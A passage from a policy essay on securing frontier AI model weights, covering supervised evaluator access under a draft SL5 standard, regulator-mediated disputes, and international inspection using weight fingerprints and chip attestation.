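The researchers would like a copy of the weights on their own machines, and the security staff would rather give them no access, and both positions are reasonable. An attacker who can't break into a developer may well try its evaluators next, and METR, a likely choice for such a study, has already been a target. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that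 they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

The sensible compromise is to let outside researchers do their study where the weights are kept. The draft SL5 standard would let outsiders enter the protected area if a fully cleared employee stayed with them and the company logged what they did. The researchers could analyse the records inside and take out only the results, which might fit in a few megabytes.

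The draft's rule on tested and signed code would still slow the researchers down. If each review took two days and they went through 50 versions of their program, the reviews would add 100 days. They could save most of that time by developing the program on an open-weight model outside and bringing in only the last few versions. Some problems would appear only on the real model, so the reviewers would have to work quickly when those problems arose.

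The developer's head of security shouldn't have the final say on whether the study goes ahead, and neither should the researchers, who may underestimate how attractive a target they are. A regulator could give accredited evaluators the right to carry out necessary tests and let the security staff choose the room, the equipment and the supervision. If the two sides couldn't agree within, say, ten days, the regulator would decide.

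What happens while the developer and evaluator are arguing is just as important. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release its model if CAISI doesn't finish in time, so a developer could gain by prolonging talks about secure access. ARI would halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a protection is in dispute. Applying that rule to access would give the developer a strong reason to find a secure room quickly. It would also let an unreasonable evaluator delay a model, so the regulator must be able to overrule the evaluator too.

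### What an international body could check

Every international inspector would be another possible insider threat, and some would come from countries whose intelligence services want the weights. Inspectors would therefore have to do their work without learning much that could help someone steal them.

| What it would check | What inspectors would need | What a thief could learn from them |
|---|---|---|
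| Which model is running on declared machines | A fingerprint of the weights and signed statements from the chips | Very little |
| Whether a physical limit on outgoing data is in place | A look at the device, and a seal to put on it | The layout of one connection |
| Whether a national authority has tested the defences | Dates, the class of attacker and whether repairs are complete | Which sites are weak, if the results name them |
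| Whether undeclared copies exist | A search of the company's machines | A great deal |
| Whether the defences would stop a state | Detailed plans and secret intelligence | Nearly everything |

The fingerprint is the most promising of these tools. A standard mathematical procedure turns the whole weights file into a 32-byte code. Changing a single weight changes the code, but nobody can recover the weights from the code. The developer would give the inspectorate the code for each declared model.

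Inspectors would also need proof that a machine was running the model with that code. The hardware attestation that Thiergart and colleagues want from AI chips could provide it. If each chip's signed record included the fingerprint of the weights, an inspector in another country could confirm which model was running without receiving any of its weights.

This method applies only to machines that the company or its government has declared, so it would miss a secret data centre. It also depends on the chip manufacturer, because anyone who has the manufacturer's keys can forge a statement. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would have little reason to trust their signatures. Governments might have to agree on a separate checking device that both sides could take apart and examine before installation.

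An inspectorate would be most useful for verifying promises between states, such as an agreement to keep a certain model switched off. A signed record could reveal that someone had restarted it on a declared machine, a kind of diversion that a company's own security staff can't be relied on to report. Protection against theft is better left to each country, as it is for nuclear material, because the governments that send inspectors may include some that are trying to steal the weights, and no developer could safely show them how its defences work.
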